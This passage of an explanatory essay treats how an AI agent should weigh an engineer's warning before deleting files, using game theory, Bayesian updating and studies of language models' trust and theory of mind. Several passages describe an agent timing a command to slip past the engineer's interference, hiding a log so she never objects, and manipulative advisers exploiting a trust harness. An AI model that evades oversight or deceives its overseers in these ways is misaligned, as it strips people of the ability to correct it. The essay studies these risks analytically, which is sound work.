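A manipulator who knows the system could name a real job that has nothing to do with the old files. If half of the manipulator's invented warnings passed the check, finding the job would raise the probability of harm only to 27%. The agent would then need to find out which files the job reads. Once it knows that, it no longer matters who wrote the warning, though the writer has still saved the agent some work by suggesting where to look.

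### Talk that costs nothing

Often the agent can't check what the speaker says. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it can't be checked and the speaker gives up nothing by making it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

Suppose the agent must wait before deleting the files, and the right wait is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 10 days. The engineer knows the right length but always prefers one day more. For both of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual wait and the one they prefer.

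She wants the agent to wait one day longer than it should, so if it believed whatever number she gave, she would add a day. Knowing this, the agent would subtract a day, so she would add two. The agent therefore can't rely on an exact number from her, but it can rely on a rougher message. Suppose she says only "short" when the right wait is under 3 days and "long" when it is over 3. The agent then waits 1.5 days or 6.5 days, the averages of the ranges 0 to 3 and 3 to 10. If the right wait is exactly 3 days, she would like 4, which is 2.5 days from either result, so she has no reason to prefer one message. If the right wait is 2 days, she would like 3, and "short" gets her closer. She does best by telling the truth, and the agent does best by believing her. Economists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

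Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the rule for finding the boundaries between messages in a case like this:

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

Here each $\theta$ is a boundary and $b$ is the extra time the speaker wants. When $b$ is one day, the boundaries are 0, 3 and 10, and no equilibrium has more than two messages. If she wanted only half a day extra, there could be three messages, with boundaries at about 1.3 and 4.7 days. If she wanted 2.5 days or more, the agent could learn nothing from her. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general assumptions, equilibria always divide the possibilities into ranges like these. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

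A small bias does less damage when the possibilities are far apart. If the right wait is either 0 or 10 days and the engineer wants one day more than that, she won't say 10 when the answer is 0, because that would get her 10 days when she wanted 1. An agent can therefore trust her on a yes-or-no question about billing even if it can't trust her estimate of how long to wait.

The manipulator in the table has a much bigger bias. She wants the deletion delayed whatever the truth is, and Wolitzky notes that a listener learns nothing when there are two possible actions and the speaker always wants the same one. If any message worked better than the others, she would send it every time.

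Shared interests don't guarantee communication either, because every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. If the agent ignores all messages, the engineer has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she types at random, the agent is right to ignore her.

A speaker with a fixed goal can sometimes still be informative about a question where lying wouldn't help her. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants the buyer to take either one. Each product is worth somewhere between 0 and 1 to the buyer, and so is keeping the money. The seller can't credibly say that both products are wonderful, but she gains nothing by lying about which is better. If she names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer is better off too. Similarly, someone who wants to delay any deletion might honestly tell the agent which of two deletions is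 riskier. Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, because a slight preference for one product, such as a larger profit on it, could determine which one the seller says is better.

### Costly signals and proof

A listener can also learn from a biased speaker if false claims cost more than true ones. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it doesn't make anyone more productive.

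Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have 0.5 left after paying for the education, so he skips it and takes the wage of 1. A more productive applicant would have 1.25 left, so she gets the education. The employers' belief that educated people are more productive is then true. The same happens with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. Below 1, everyone would get the education, and above 2, nobody would.

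The signal depends on objecting being more work for a manipulator than for an honest engineer. If the agent made everyone who objects fill in an hour-long form, the form would take both the same time. It would mostly screen out people who don't care much, and a manipulator may care a great deal. A better rule would require anyone who blocks a deletion to write a report if billing turns out to have been safe. Someone who made up the danger would then have to spend several hours on the report, which someone who was right would not have to write.

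Such a rule can discourage useful warnings. An honest engineer who thinks there is a 20% chance of a billing failure would have to write the report four times out of five, so she might keep quiet, although the agent would want to know about a 20% risk. Signalling can also waste resources. Autor, in *Lecture Note 20 — Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, points out that the information may be worth less to society than it costs to produce. In Spence's example, the more productive applicants pay 0.75 each for a signal that doesn't increase their output.

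In a third case, the speaker can show proof. Models of this kind, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, assume that people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the engineer wants the longest possible delay and has a log showing how many jobs still read the old files. The number is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The agent will wait one day for each job it expects to find.

If nobody showed the log, the agent would expect 1.5 jobs on average, so an engineer whose log lists 2 or 3 jobs would show it. Silence would then mean 0 or 1 jobs, an average of 0.5, so an engineer with one job would show the log too. Silence can then only mean that there are no jobs, so the agent always learns the true number, even though the engineer only wants a delay.

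This works only if the agent knows that she has the log and that she loses nothing by showing it. If there is a 50% chance that she has never looked at it, her silence is ambiguous again, and the agent would expect about 1.2 jobs when she says nothing. An engineer whose log shows only one job then does better by hiding it.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes proof and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. A typed warning in a company chat probably falls between them. The engineer can type whatever she likes, but her name is next to it, and her colleagues may find out if she lied.

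A speaker who can't lie can still mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Fang, Guan and colleagues that suggests listeners often fail to guard against this. If the engineer shows the agent one log entry from last year in which billing read the old files, the entry may be genuine, but the agent should ask what this month's entries look like.

### Warnings, threats and bluffs

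An agent can tell a warning from a threat by asking whether the harm would still happen if the speaker did nothing. When an engineer says "It will break billing," she is giving a warning, because the harm would happen even if she went home. "If you run that, I'll revoke your access" is a threat, because she would cause the harm herself. Some statements, such as "You'll regret running that," could be either.

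The agent needs to know whether it is facing a warning or a threat because they are evidence of different things. A warning is evidence about billing to the extent that the engineer is informed and sincere. A threat is mainly evidence of what she wants and what she might do. If engineers who know of a real danger and engineers who are protecting their own projects threaten equally often, her threat has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the agent's estimate of the risk to billing. An agent that mistakes a threat for a warning will overestimate that risk, and one that mistakes a warning for a threat may start investigating her permissions when it should be checking the files.

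A bluff is a threat that the speaker wouldn't carry out or a warning that she doesn't believe, like the one about the invented refund job. To judge a threat, the agent has to consider what she would want after the deletion. Revoking the agent's access won't bring the files back, so she may not bother, unless she wants to make an example of it. To judge a warning, the agent has to consider whether she would have typed the same one about a safe deletion.

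### What happens once people know

So far, the proportion of manipulators has been fixed. But if people find out that the agent stops whenever somebody names a job that might fail, anyone who wants a delay has a reason to name one. With the numbers in the table, the probability of harm after a detailed warning falls from 77% with no manipulators to 18% when they make up 10% of the people who might object, and to 9% when they make up 30%.

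An agent that relied on its old records would miss this change. Suppose it ignored all warnings for a year and later found that 77% of the detailed ones were right. Lying achieved nothing during that year. If the agent uses the figure to justify stopping for every detailed warning, the figure will no longer hold, because people will then be able to make the agent stop by lying.

Spence described the same loop in hiring. Employers' beliefs determine the wages they offer, the wages determine who gets an education, and the performance of the people they hire then changes or confirms their beliefs. These beliefs stop changing only when they lead to behaviour that confirms them.

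Suppose the agent stops only when the probability of harm is at least 20%. Faking a detailed warning then works until manipulators make up about 8% of the people who might object. Past that point, detailed warnings no longer stop the agent, so there is no reason to fake them. If faking is easy, the proportion of manipulators could stay near 8%, where genuine detailed warnings are barely strong enough to stop the agent.

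If the agent cancels every deletion that someone objects to, it never finds out whether the deletion would have broken billing, so it can't learn who was lying. If it sometimes tests a cancelled deletion on a copy of the database, it can keep a record of who was right. Faking a warning also becomes riskier if people know the agent runs these tests.

### Whether language models discount for motives

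Wu and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether language models consider a speaker's motives when judging what they say. In the first, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in a picture. The second player had a harder picture with the same correct answer. After guessing, the second player saw either advice from the first player, which could be dishonest, or the first player's actual estimate, presented as spied on. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their guesses further towards a spied estimate than towards advice, as people do. Both models also moved their guesses further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it.

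Telling the models to reason before answering made them give more weight to both kinds of information. In three of the four combinations of model and information type, their answers moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number. People in the original experiment moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards spied answers.

The second experiment compared models with a formula for how much a recommendation should count. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths had developed it as an extension of the speaker models described earlier. It assumes that a speaker chooses an utterance $u$ with probability

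$$P(u) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_a \left[\lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)\right] \pi(a \mid u)\right)$$

where $R_L(a)$ and $R_S(a)$ are what the listener and the speaker gain from the listener's action $a$, and $\pi(a \mid u)$ is the chance that a trusting listener would take that action. The number $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence. At 1 she cares only about the listener, and at 0 only about herself.

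For example, suppose a credit card is equally likely to be good for you, worth 1, or bad for you, worth −1. Someone either recommends it, in which case a trusting listener would get it, or says nothing. With $\beta$ at 2, these are the probabilities that the card is good after a recommendation:

| Speaker | No bonus | Bonus worth 4 to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Friend ($\lambda$ = 0.8) | 83% | 66% |
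| Stranger ($\lambda$ = 0.2) | 60% | 50% |

A stranger with a large bonus would recommend the card more than 99% of the time whether it was good or bad, so the recommendation is almost no evidence that the card is good. The bonus also weakens the friend's recommendation, but it keeps much of its strength as evidence because she wouldn't like to see you stuck with a bad card.

Wu and colleagues gave the models recommendations for a credit card, a medical treatment and a house. Each came from one of four speakers, such as a stranger or a close friend, who had one of four incentives. The models rated the quality of the product, how much the speaker cared about the listener, and how much the incentive was worth to the speaker. The researchers put the ratings for care and incentive into the formula and checked whether its predictions matched the quality ratings.

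The correlations were between 0.79 and 0.91 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The three models trained to reason at length had lower correlations, with 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one. Three smaller models scored between 0.29 and 0.61.

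These scores measure whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other. A model that wrongly judged strangers to be devoted to its welfare could still score highly, as long as it gave their recommendations correspondingly high weight. But the four models with the best scores also agreed closely with people's judgements (correlations above 0.9), so they probably didn't make this kind of mistake.

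In the third experiment, the researchers took 300 sponsor messages from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the product, the YouTuber's trustworthiness and the value of the sponsorship deal to the YouTuber. This time the correlations with the formula were all below 0.2, and some were about zero. Asking the models to consider the YouTuber's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, eight of them significantly, but the highest was only 0.31. With that instruction, the formula generally fitted the models' ratings better for short messages than for long ones.

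Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra information in real advertisements distracted the models from the speaker's motives. That is plausible, but the low correlations don't show that the models were gullible. A model may have reasonably used the sponsor message's description of the product, which the formula leaves out. Every YouTuber was also paid, so the incentives may have varied less than in the second experiment, which would tend to lower the correlation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might do better.

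### Agents with an adviser

The more recent experiment by Robinson and colleagues, mentioned at the start, tests what models do. It separates motives from competence unusually well because the adviser, played by GPT-5, always had the right answer. The researchers told the adviser either to help or to mislead, and told the agent only that it would receive suggestions from an external adviser.

In four web-navigation tasks, the agent had to find a safe download among real malware sites. Ten shopping tasks each offered four listings, one of which was a real scam. In ten coding tasks, the agent had to choose among four proposed changes to a program without being able to run them.

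In one shopping task, the agent was choosing a 1969 sports car. The harmful adviser recommended a convertible at about half the price of the others and presented the low price as a saving. The helpful adviser said the same price was a reason for caution. The agent could see the price for itself, so it didn't need to trust either adviser to notice that the car was suspiciously cheap.

Harmful advice lowered the six models' scores by an average of 40.6 percentage points, while good advice raised them by 19.9. The drop from harmful advice was 50 points in web navigation, 46 in shopping and 26 in coding. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero in web navigation but only from 70% to 60% in coding. Its web navigation result is much less precise than it looks, because there were only four tasks, each worth 25 points. Models that did better without advice weren't reliably better at resisting bad advice.

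When the models scored the suggestions from −1 to 1, they gave good advice an average of 0.54 and harmful advice an average of −0.47. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trusted the adviser too readily and didn't evaluate the advice unless someone asked them to. Some averages were closer to zero, though. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful suggestions an average of only −0.17, and in web navigation even good suggestions averaged only 0.05.

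The researchers then built a program around the models, which they call a vigilance harness, to make them use these scores. One query to the model works out which action the adviser is recommending. A second scores that action, $v$, without seeing the adviser's arguments. A third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The harness keeps a trust level $\lambda$ for the adviser, starting at 0.5, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

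$$p = \frac{\frac{1+v}{2}\,\lambda}{\frac{1+v}{2}\,\lambda + \frac{1-v}{2}\,(1-\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.5\,|v|\,(p - \lambda)$$

Suppose the model gives the recommended action a score of −0.5. The probability of such advice is 0.25 if the adviser is benevolent and 0.75 if he is malicious, so $p$ is 0.25. The harness moves trust only a quarter of the way from 0.5 to 0.25, so trust falls to 0.4375. The harness then compares trust with $\tau$, an estimate of how often the model succeeds by itself, which was about 0.7 on average. If the adviser and the model disagree, the agent follows the one with the higher number, so here it ignores the advice.

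The harness raised success under harmful advice by 36.4 points, from 31% to 67%, but lowered it under good advice by 17.2 points, from 91% to 74%. The formula explains much of this drop. The agent makes only one decision in the shopping and coding tasks, so trust has only one chance to rise above 0.5. With $\tau$ at 0.7, trust rises far enough only if the model scores the advice at about 0.9 or higher. Good advice averaged 0.92 in coding but 0.65 in shopping, where the agent with the harness did only slightly better than it did with no adviser.

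Without any advice, the models succeeded 71% of the time. If harmful and helpful advisers were equally common, an agent that ignored every adviser would therefore have done about as well as one with the harness. If fewer than about a third of advisers were harmful, an agent without the harness would have succeeded more often than one with it. But success rates don't measure how much worse it is to install a virus than to miss a bargain, and that difference could justify the harness even when harmful advisers are rare.

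A simpler remedy was to tell the agent that the advice might be manipulative and to follow it only if the agent agreed. This raised success by 18.1 points when the advice was harmful but lowered it by 15.6 points when the advice was good. The instruction helped in web navigation and shopping but hardly at all in coding.

These tests didn't cover another weakness of the harness, because the harmful adviser was told to mislead the agent throughout. Suppose an adviser makes three good suggestions, each with a score of 0.8, and trust rises to 0.85. He then recommends something the model scores at −0.5. Trust falls only to 0.80, still above 0.7, so the agent follows advice it has just judged harmful. A manipulative engineer could exploit this by giving a few accurate warnings before the one she needs the agent to believe.

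## How the new beliefs change the decision

The agent has now estimated how likely the deletion is to break billing, and it has to decide whether to run the command. The engineer's warning can affect that decision by changing what the agent believes about the files, about what she wants, or about what she will do next.

In the simplest case, the agent changes what it believes about the files. If it now thinks billing may still read them, and it wants the invoices to go out, it has a reason to stop. That reason would be just as good if the information had come from a log instead of a person.

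### What she wants

A warning can also change how much the agent thinks an outcome matters to her. Perhaps it had assumed that she would accept a few hours without invoices to free up disk space, and the urgency of her message suggests that she wouldn't. The agent should now count a billing failure as worse, even though the deletion is no more likely to cause one.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns from people's words in this way. In one version, a person sees a simulated car heading for some traffic cones, turns the steering wheel and says, "Stay away from the cones!" The car plans its route using weights that represent how much the person cares about each feature, such as distance from cones or puddles. The turn of the wheel is ambiguous because steering away from the cones may also take the car away from a puddle.

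A language model reads the sentence and estimates which features it is about, how much their weights should change, and how clear the sentence is about each change. Under the method's assumptions, the most probable change in one weight is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\Delta\Phi + \mu / v_L}{1/v_P + 1/v_L}$$

Here $\Delta\Phi$ is how much the steering changed the feature, $\mu$ is the change in weight inferred from the words, and $v_L$ is the uncertainty of that inference. $v_P$ controls how freely the weight can change, and it is small for features the sentence isn't about.

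Suppose the turn increases the distance from the cones and from the puddle by 1 each. If the person says nothing and $v_P$ is 1, both weights rise by 1. If the person's words suggest a rise of 2 for cones and $v_L$ is 0.25, the weight for cones rises by 1.8. The sentence doesn't mention puddles, so $v_P$ for puddles might be 0.01, and their weight rises by only 0.01. The car will now keep clear of cones without avoiding puddles.

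Abi Nader and colleagues report that their method reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70%, compared with using physical corrections alone or combining them with words by simpler rules. The method assumes that people choose their words to bring the car's driving closer to their real preferences, so it would learn the wrong weights from someone who mentioned the cones just to get the car into another lane.

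### What she will do next

The engineer's threat to revoke the agent's access can change the decision even when the deletion is harmless. Suppose the agent is certain that the deletion is safe and has a utility of 10, and that losing access has a utility of −40. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that she will carry out the threat, running the command has an expected utility of 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2, so the agent should leave the files alone.

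An agent has a reason to make this kind of prediction whatever its goals are. Even if it didn't care about billing or about her, it would want to know whether she might revoke its access or restore the files. It could also use the prediction to avoid her interference, by running the command while she is at lunch. So an agent can update its beliefs correctly from what someone says and still not do what that person asks.

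Language models already make predictions like these. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 played against each other in simulated nuclear crises and forecast each other's next moves. On an escalation ladder that puts strategic nuclear war at 1,000, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. The paper describes the forecasts as often accurate but sometimes catastrophically wrong when accuracy mattered most, so a low average error doesn't make it safe to act on them.

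### When the agent should stop

For the rest of the billing example, the agent cares only about the consequences of the deletion. A safe deletion is worth 10, a harmful one is worth −100, and leaving the files alone is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability of harm, the expected utility of running the command is

$$EU(\text{run}) = 10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

This is above 0 only if $p$ is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. Before the warning, $p$ was 5%, so running the command was worth 4.5 and the agent should have gone ahead. The vague warning raised $p$ to 19%, which makes running it worth about −11, so the agent should stop. The deletion is still about four times as likely to be safe as harmful, but a harmful deletion would lose ten times as much as a safe one would gain.

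In general, if a safe deletion gains $G$ and a harmful one loses $L$, the threshold is $G/(G+L)$. Suppose the company has a backup and can restore billing within an hour, so $L$ is only 20. The threshold rises to one third, and the agent should run the command despite the vague warning. About one time in five, the engineer will be right and billing will break, but running the command is still the right choice given what the agent knows, because it is worth 4.3 on average.

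An agent with strong evidence beforehand can also be right not to change its decision after a true warning. The 9.1% threshold equals odds of 1 to 10, and the vague warning multiplies the odds of harm by about 4.5, so the warning can change the decision only if the probability of harm was between about 2.2% and 9.1% beforehand. If the probability was already higher, the agent would have left the files alone anyway, and if it was lower, the agent should run the command even after the warning. For example, if the agent had confirmed that billing uses new files and put the risk at 1%, the warning would raise the risk only to about 4%.

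The threshold also depends on how well the agent understands what the company values. If a billing failure costs 100 but the agent thinks it costs 40, its threshold will be 20%. It will then wrongly run the command at 19%, even though its conclusion about the files is right.

### When to check first

The agent may be able to test the deletion before deciding, for example by running the billing software on a copy of the database. If the test always gives the right answer, the agent can run the command when it is safe and leave the files alone when it isn't, which is worth $10(1-p)$ on average. The value of information is how much better one expects to do by learning something before choosing. For this test, it is

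$$V(p) = \begin{cases} 100p & \text{if } p \le 1/11 \\ 10(1-p) & \text{if } p \ge 1/11 \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the agent would have run the command without the test, so the test helps by preventing harmful deletions, each valued at -100. Above the threshold, the agent would have left the files alone, so the test helps by finding safe deletions, each worth 10.

| What the agent has seen | Probability of harm | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Best choice if the test costs 6 |
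|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning yet | 5% | Run the command | 5.0 | Run the command |
| The vague warning | 19% | Leave the files | 8.1 | Test first |
| The detailed warning | 77% | Leave the files | 2.3 | Leave the files |

The test is worth the most at the threshold, about 9.1. The detailed warning is much stronger evidence than the vague one, but it makes the test less valuable, because the test would probably confirm that the agent should leave the files alone. If running the test meant losing only 2 in value, the agent should run it in all three cases, including before anyone had objected.

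Asking the engineer usually takes less effort than running a test, but it is less conclusive. Suppose that after the vague warning the agent asks whether she has any evidence about what billing reads, and she answers honestly. There is a 22% chance that she says yes, which raises the probability of harm to 70%, so the agent leaves the files alone. There is a 78% chance that she says no, which returns the probability of harm to 5%, so the agent can run the command, which is worth 4.5. The question is therefore worth about 3.5. It would be worth nothing if she would say yes whether or not she had evidence.

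Some information changes the agent's beliefs without being worth anything. Suppose the agent has seen only the notification. If the rest of her message contains the detail about the refund job, the probability of harm rises to 77%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 10%. Both figures are above the threshold, so the agent would leave the files alone either way. But if it could also run the test for 6, reading on would be worth about 0.5, because the agent would skip the test if it found the detail.

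The agent can also give her a chance to object before it acts. With the same numbers, she would send the vague warning about 9% of the time, and each warning would keep the agent from making a choice worth about −11. Waiting is therefore worth about 1, so the agent should wait if the delay would reduce the value of the outcome by less than that. The off-switch game, a model of a machine that can let a person decide whether it goes ahead, uses the same kind of calculation.

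### Choosing a question

When there are many possible questions, an agent needs a way to compare them. A common method is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which measures how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 0 bits when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. If $\theta$ is what the agent wants to know and $y$ is the answer to question $x$, the expected information gain is

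$$EIG(x) = H[p(y \mid x)] - E_{\theta}\left[H[p(y \mid \theta, x)]\right]$$

The first term is how uncertain the agent is about the answer. The second is how uncertain it would still be if it knew $\theta$.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify a famous person. Asking whether the person is European might score 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because the answer is hard to predict now but would be obvious if the player knew who the person was. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal might score 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. The answer is almost as hard to predict now, but it would still be hard to predict if the player knew who the person was, so it doesn't help to identify them.

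BED-LLM is a program that makes a language model ask questions in this way. The model lists possible people, discards those that don't fit the answers so far, and treats the rest as equally likely. It then suggests questions and estimates how the answers would differ for each remaining person. The program calculates the expected information gain of each question, asks the one with the highest, and repeats.

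Across six models and three sets of 100 things to guess, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over asking the model directly for its next question. GPT-4o went from 45% to 93% on animals and from 45% to 86% on celebrities. When the researchers removed the step that discards guesses inconsistent with earlier answers, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell to 25%, below the 45% it reached without BED-LLM. A good rule for choosing questions was of little use when the model's beliefs contradicted those answers.

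In a second test, the program asked five questions about someone's taste in films and then recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings, though the improvement was smaller because direct prompting already worked fairly well. Other language models played the people, answering the questions and rating the films. The answers in both tests were meant to be truthful, so the results don't show how well the method would work on an engineer who was confused or had something to hide.

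Expected information gain also ignores how much the agent stands to gain or lose. In the billing example, reading the rest of the engineer's message provides an expected 0.19 bits or so about whether the deletion is harmful, but has no value for choosing between running the command and leaving the files. Learning which of two jobs would fail could provide a full bit of information, but if both failures would be equally bad, the agent would make the same choice either way.

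*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* acknowledges this about the Bayesian program that it uses as a teacher, which considers only the next answer and not the final score. Li, Chang and Garcia trained Llama-3.1-8B to copy this program's questions and its written beliefs on three tasks:

| Task | Before training | After training | The Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out three hidden circuits: success rate | 0% | 93% | 100% |
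| Choosing the best film for a user: success rate | 3% | 35% | 41% |
| Guessing a secret word: average attempts | 32 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The film result looks better on the task's main score, which also gives credit for good recommendations that aren't the best one. The trained model scored 90 out of 100 on this measure, compared with 93 for the Bayesian program and 84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model in the benchmark's original results.

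The researchers also trained versions that copied the program's questions and final decisions but not its written beliefs. On circuits, this worked just as well, because each answer directly reveals part of the solution. On films, the success rate was only 8.5%, and giving the model the Bayesian program's questions hardly helped. But when the researchers gave the model's own questions and answers to a program that could draw the best conclusion from them, it recovered much of the lost success, so the model had asked useful questions but failed to use the answers.

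The training didn't carry over to new kinds of task. When the researchers trained a model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it did no better than the original model.

### Recognising a belief and using it

Language models also have trouble using what they infer about people's beliefs. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story leaves out whether she knows about the mould, so a reader has to realise that she can't see inside the can.

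Each story comes with three questions. In Mary's story, the first asks whether she is likely to be aware of the mould. The second asks whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. The third states that she paid and asks whether that was reasonable. The last two questions test applied theory of mind, which means using a mental state to predict, judge or act, rather than just naming it. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

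| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, the newest model in the paper, did worse on both applied questions than o1-preview, which is about a year older. Scores far below 50% suggest that models keep making the same mistake. In one story, a neighbour sees a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o treated its own knowledge of the snake as the neighbour's, and predicted that he would keep away and call animal control because he would be worried about the snake.

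The third question is a little ambiguous, because a model could take "reasonable" to mean that buying the chips was a good idea given the mould. The prediction question doesn't have this problem. Gu and colleagues also kept a story only if all three human reviewers considered its key details and predicted actions valid.

An agent that makes this mistake could do harm even if it works out what the engineer knows. Suppose she hasn't heard that the old folder will be deleted at midnight. She will probably save tonight's report there as usual. An agent that knows she hasn't heard, but still expects her to put the report somewhere safe, won't think to warn her.

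Reminding models of their own answer to the first question helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on judgement. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less, because a model can reason at length without considering what the character knows.

Saxena and colleagues used the same stories to test whether models can't apply mental states or just don't. They tested three fairly small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 99.4% on recognition and 28.9% on behaviour, as noted at the start. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model. The results may differ because the teams prompted or scored the model differently, but both found a large gap between recognition and behaviour.

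The reminder that raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2% gave it almost no information it couldn't have supplied itself, so the improvement suggests that it often failed to use what it knew. But the new score is only 13 points better than guessing, and a hint that merely stopped the model from favouring the wrong answer could have raised its score to 50% without improving its understanding of people. Showing Llama solved examples raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on the judgement question from 26.2% to 14.0%.

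The gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, the three models' scores for recognising attitudes were at most 8.5 points higher than their scores for reasoning from characters' beliefs. On DynToM, which follows how mental states change over several scenes, Qwen-2.5-7B did better on the applied questions than on recognition. DynToM also gives the best evidence that reminders aren't always enough. Even when given a table of the correct mental states, Llama correctly answered only 22.0% of all the questions, most of which had seven or eight options.

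### Why models don't use what they know

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for the gap. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unless prompted, or represent the mental state without using it to choose an action. Reminders help some models, which supports the second explanation in those cases. The choice-trained Gemma model in the flight task is a good example of the third, because its recommendations barely depended on its belief about the user.

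A model may also be more likely to use a belief it has written down. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), models moved around a simple grid. When they chose a poor move, their internal representations often still contained the information they needed. Editing their written reasoning strongly changed which moves they favoured, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive they were had much less effect. These beliefs were about the grid, not other people, but the film-recommending Llama also did much better when it wrote its beliefs down.

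Telling a model how to reason about a partner doesn't always change what it does. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that can process images on a task that required coordinating through nonverbal signals. Instructions to reason about each other's minds at a particular level had no reliable effect on their behaviour. Most models didn't send coherent signals, and partners often failed to act on the signals they received.

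Scores for the newest models don't suggest that they have mastered beliefs about beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested several of them in September 2026. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% of its 1,800 questions correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. Another method, HopTrace, raised all four scores to between 70% and 73%. The models ran without extended thinking, so these scores may underestimate what they can do. The questions also test only whether a model can work out a nested belief, not whether it uses one.

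### Acting on other people's beliefs

A more direct test is to have a model change what someone believes. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making a character wrongly believe that an object was in a certain room. The models couldn't do this by talking. They could only move or change objects and send people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrong about where the coffee machine is, a model could let her see it in the kitchen, send her out, and then move it to the lobby.

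There were 600 tasks, some with goals about what one character believes another believes. For each one, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already come about and asked questions about it. To pass this version, a model had to answer every question correctly. These are the pass rates for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

| Model | Answering questions | Taking action |
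|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Gemini and the two larger Claude models could usually identify who believed what but had much more trouble causing people to hold those beliefs. Some of that trouble may come from having to plan a series of moves, which answering the questions doesn't require. GPT-5 did about equally well at answering the questions and causing the beliefs. It also succeeded on 74 tasks whose questions it had got wrong, so its wrong answers did not reliably predict whether it could act.

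GPT-5 was the only model that outperformed the human group. Its 40 members had each passed two simple versions of the task, but they weren't experts, and they used a click-and-drag screen. Their performance varied less than GPT-5's when the setting changed, for instance from a hotel to a military base. The characters had no goals of their own and went wherever the models sent them, so the test was much easier than dealing with an engineer who might refuse or get suspicious.

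People and models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign, because it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, so it may not last as models improve. An agent that can create beliefs in others could show the engineer the log that proves billing has moved. It could also hide the log that proves billing hasn't moved, and she would then have no reason to send a warning.

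## Why a person's words can still inform a more intelligent system

The models tested so far make obvious mistakes in handling what people tell them. Now suppose the engineer types the same warning about billing to an agent far more intelligent than she is, one that has read all the company's code and can do a month of her work in an afternoon.

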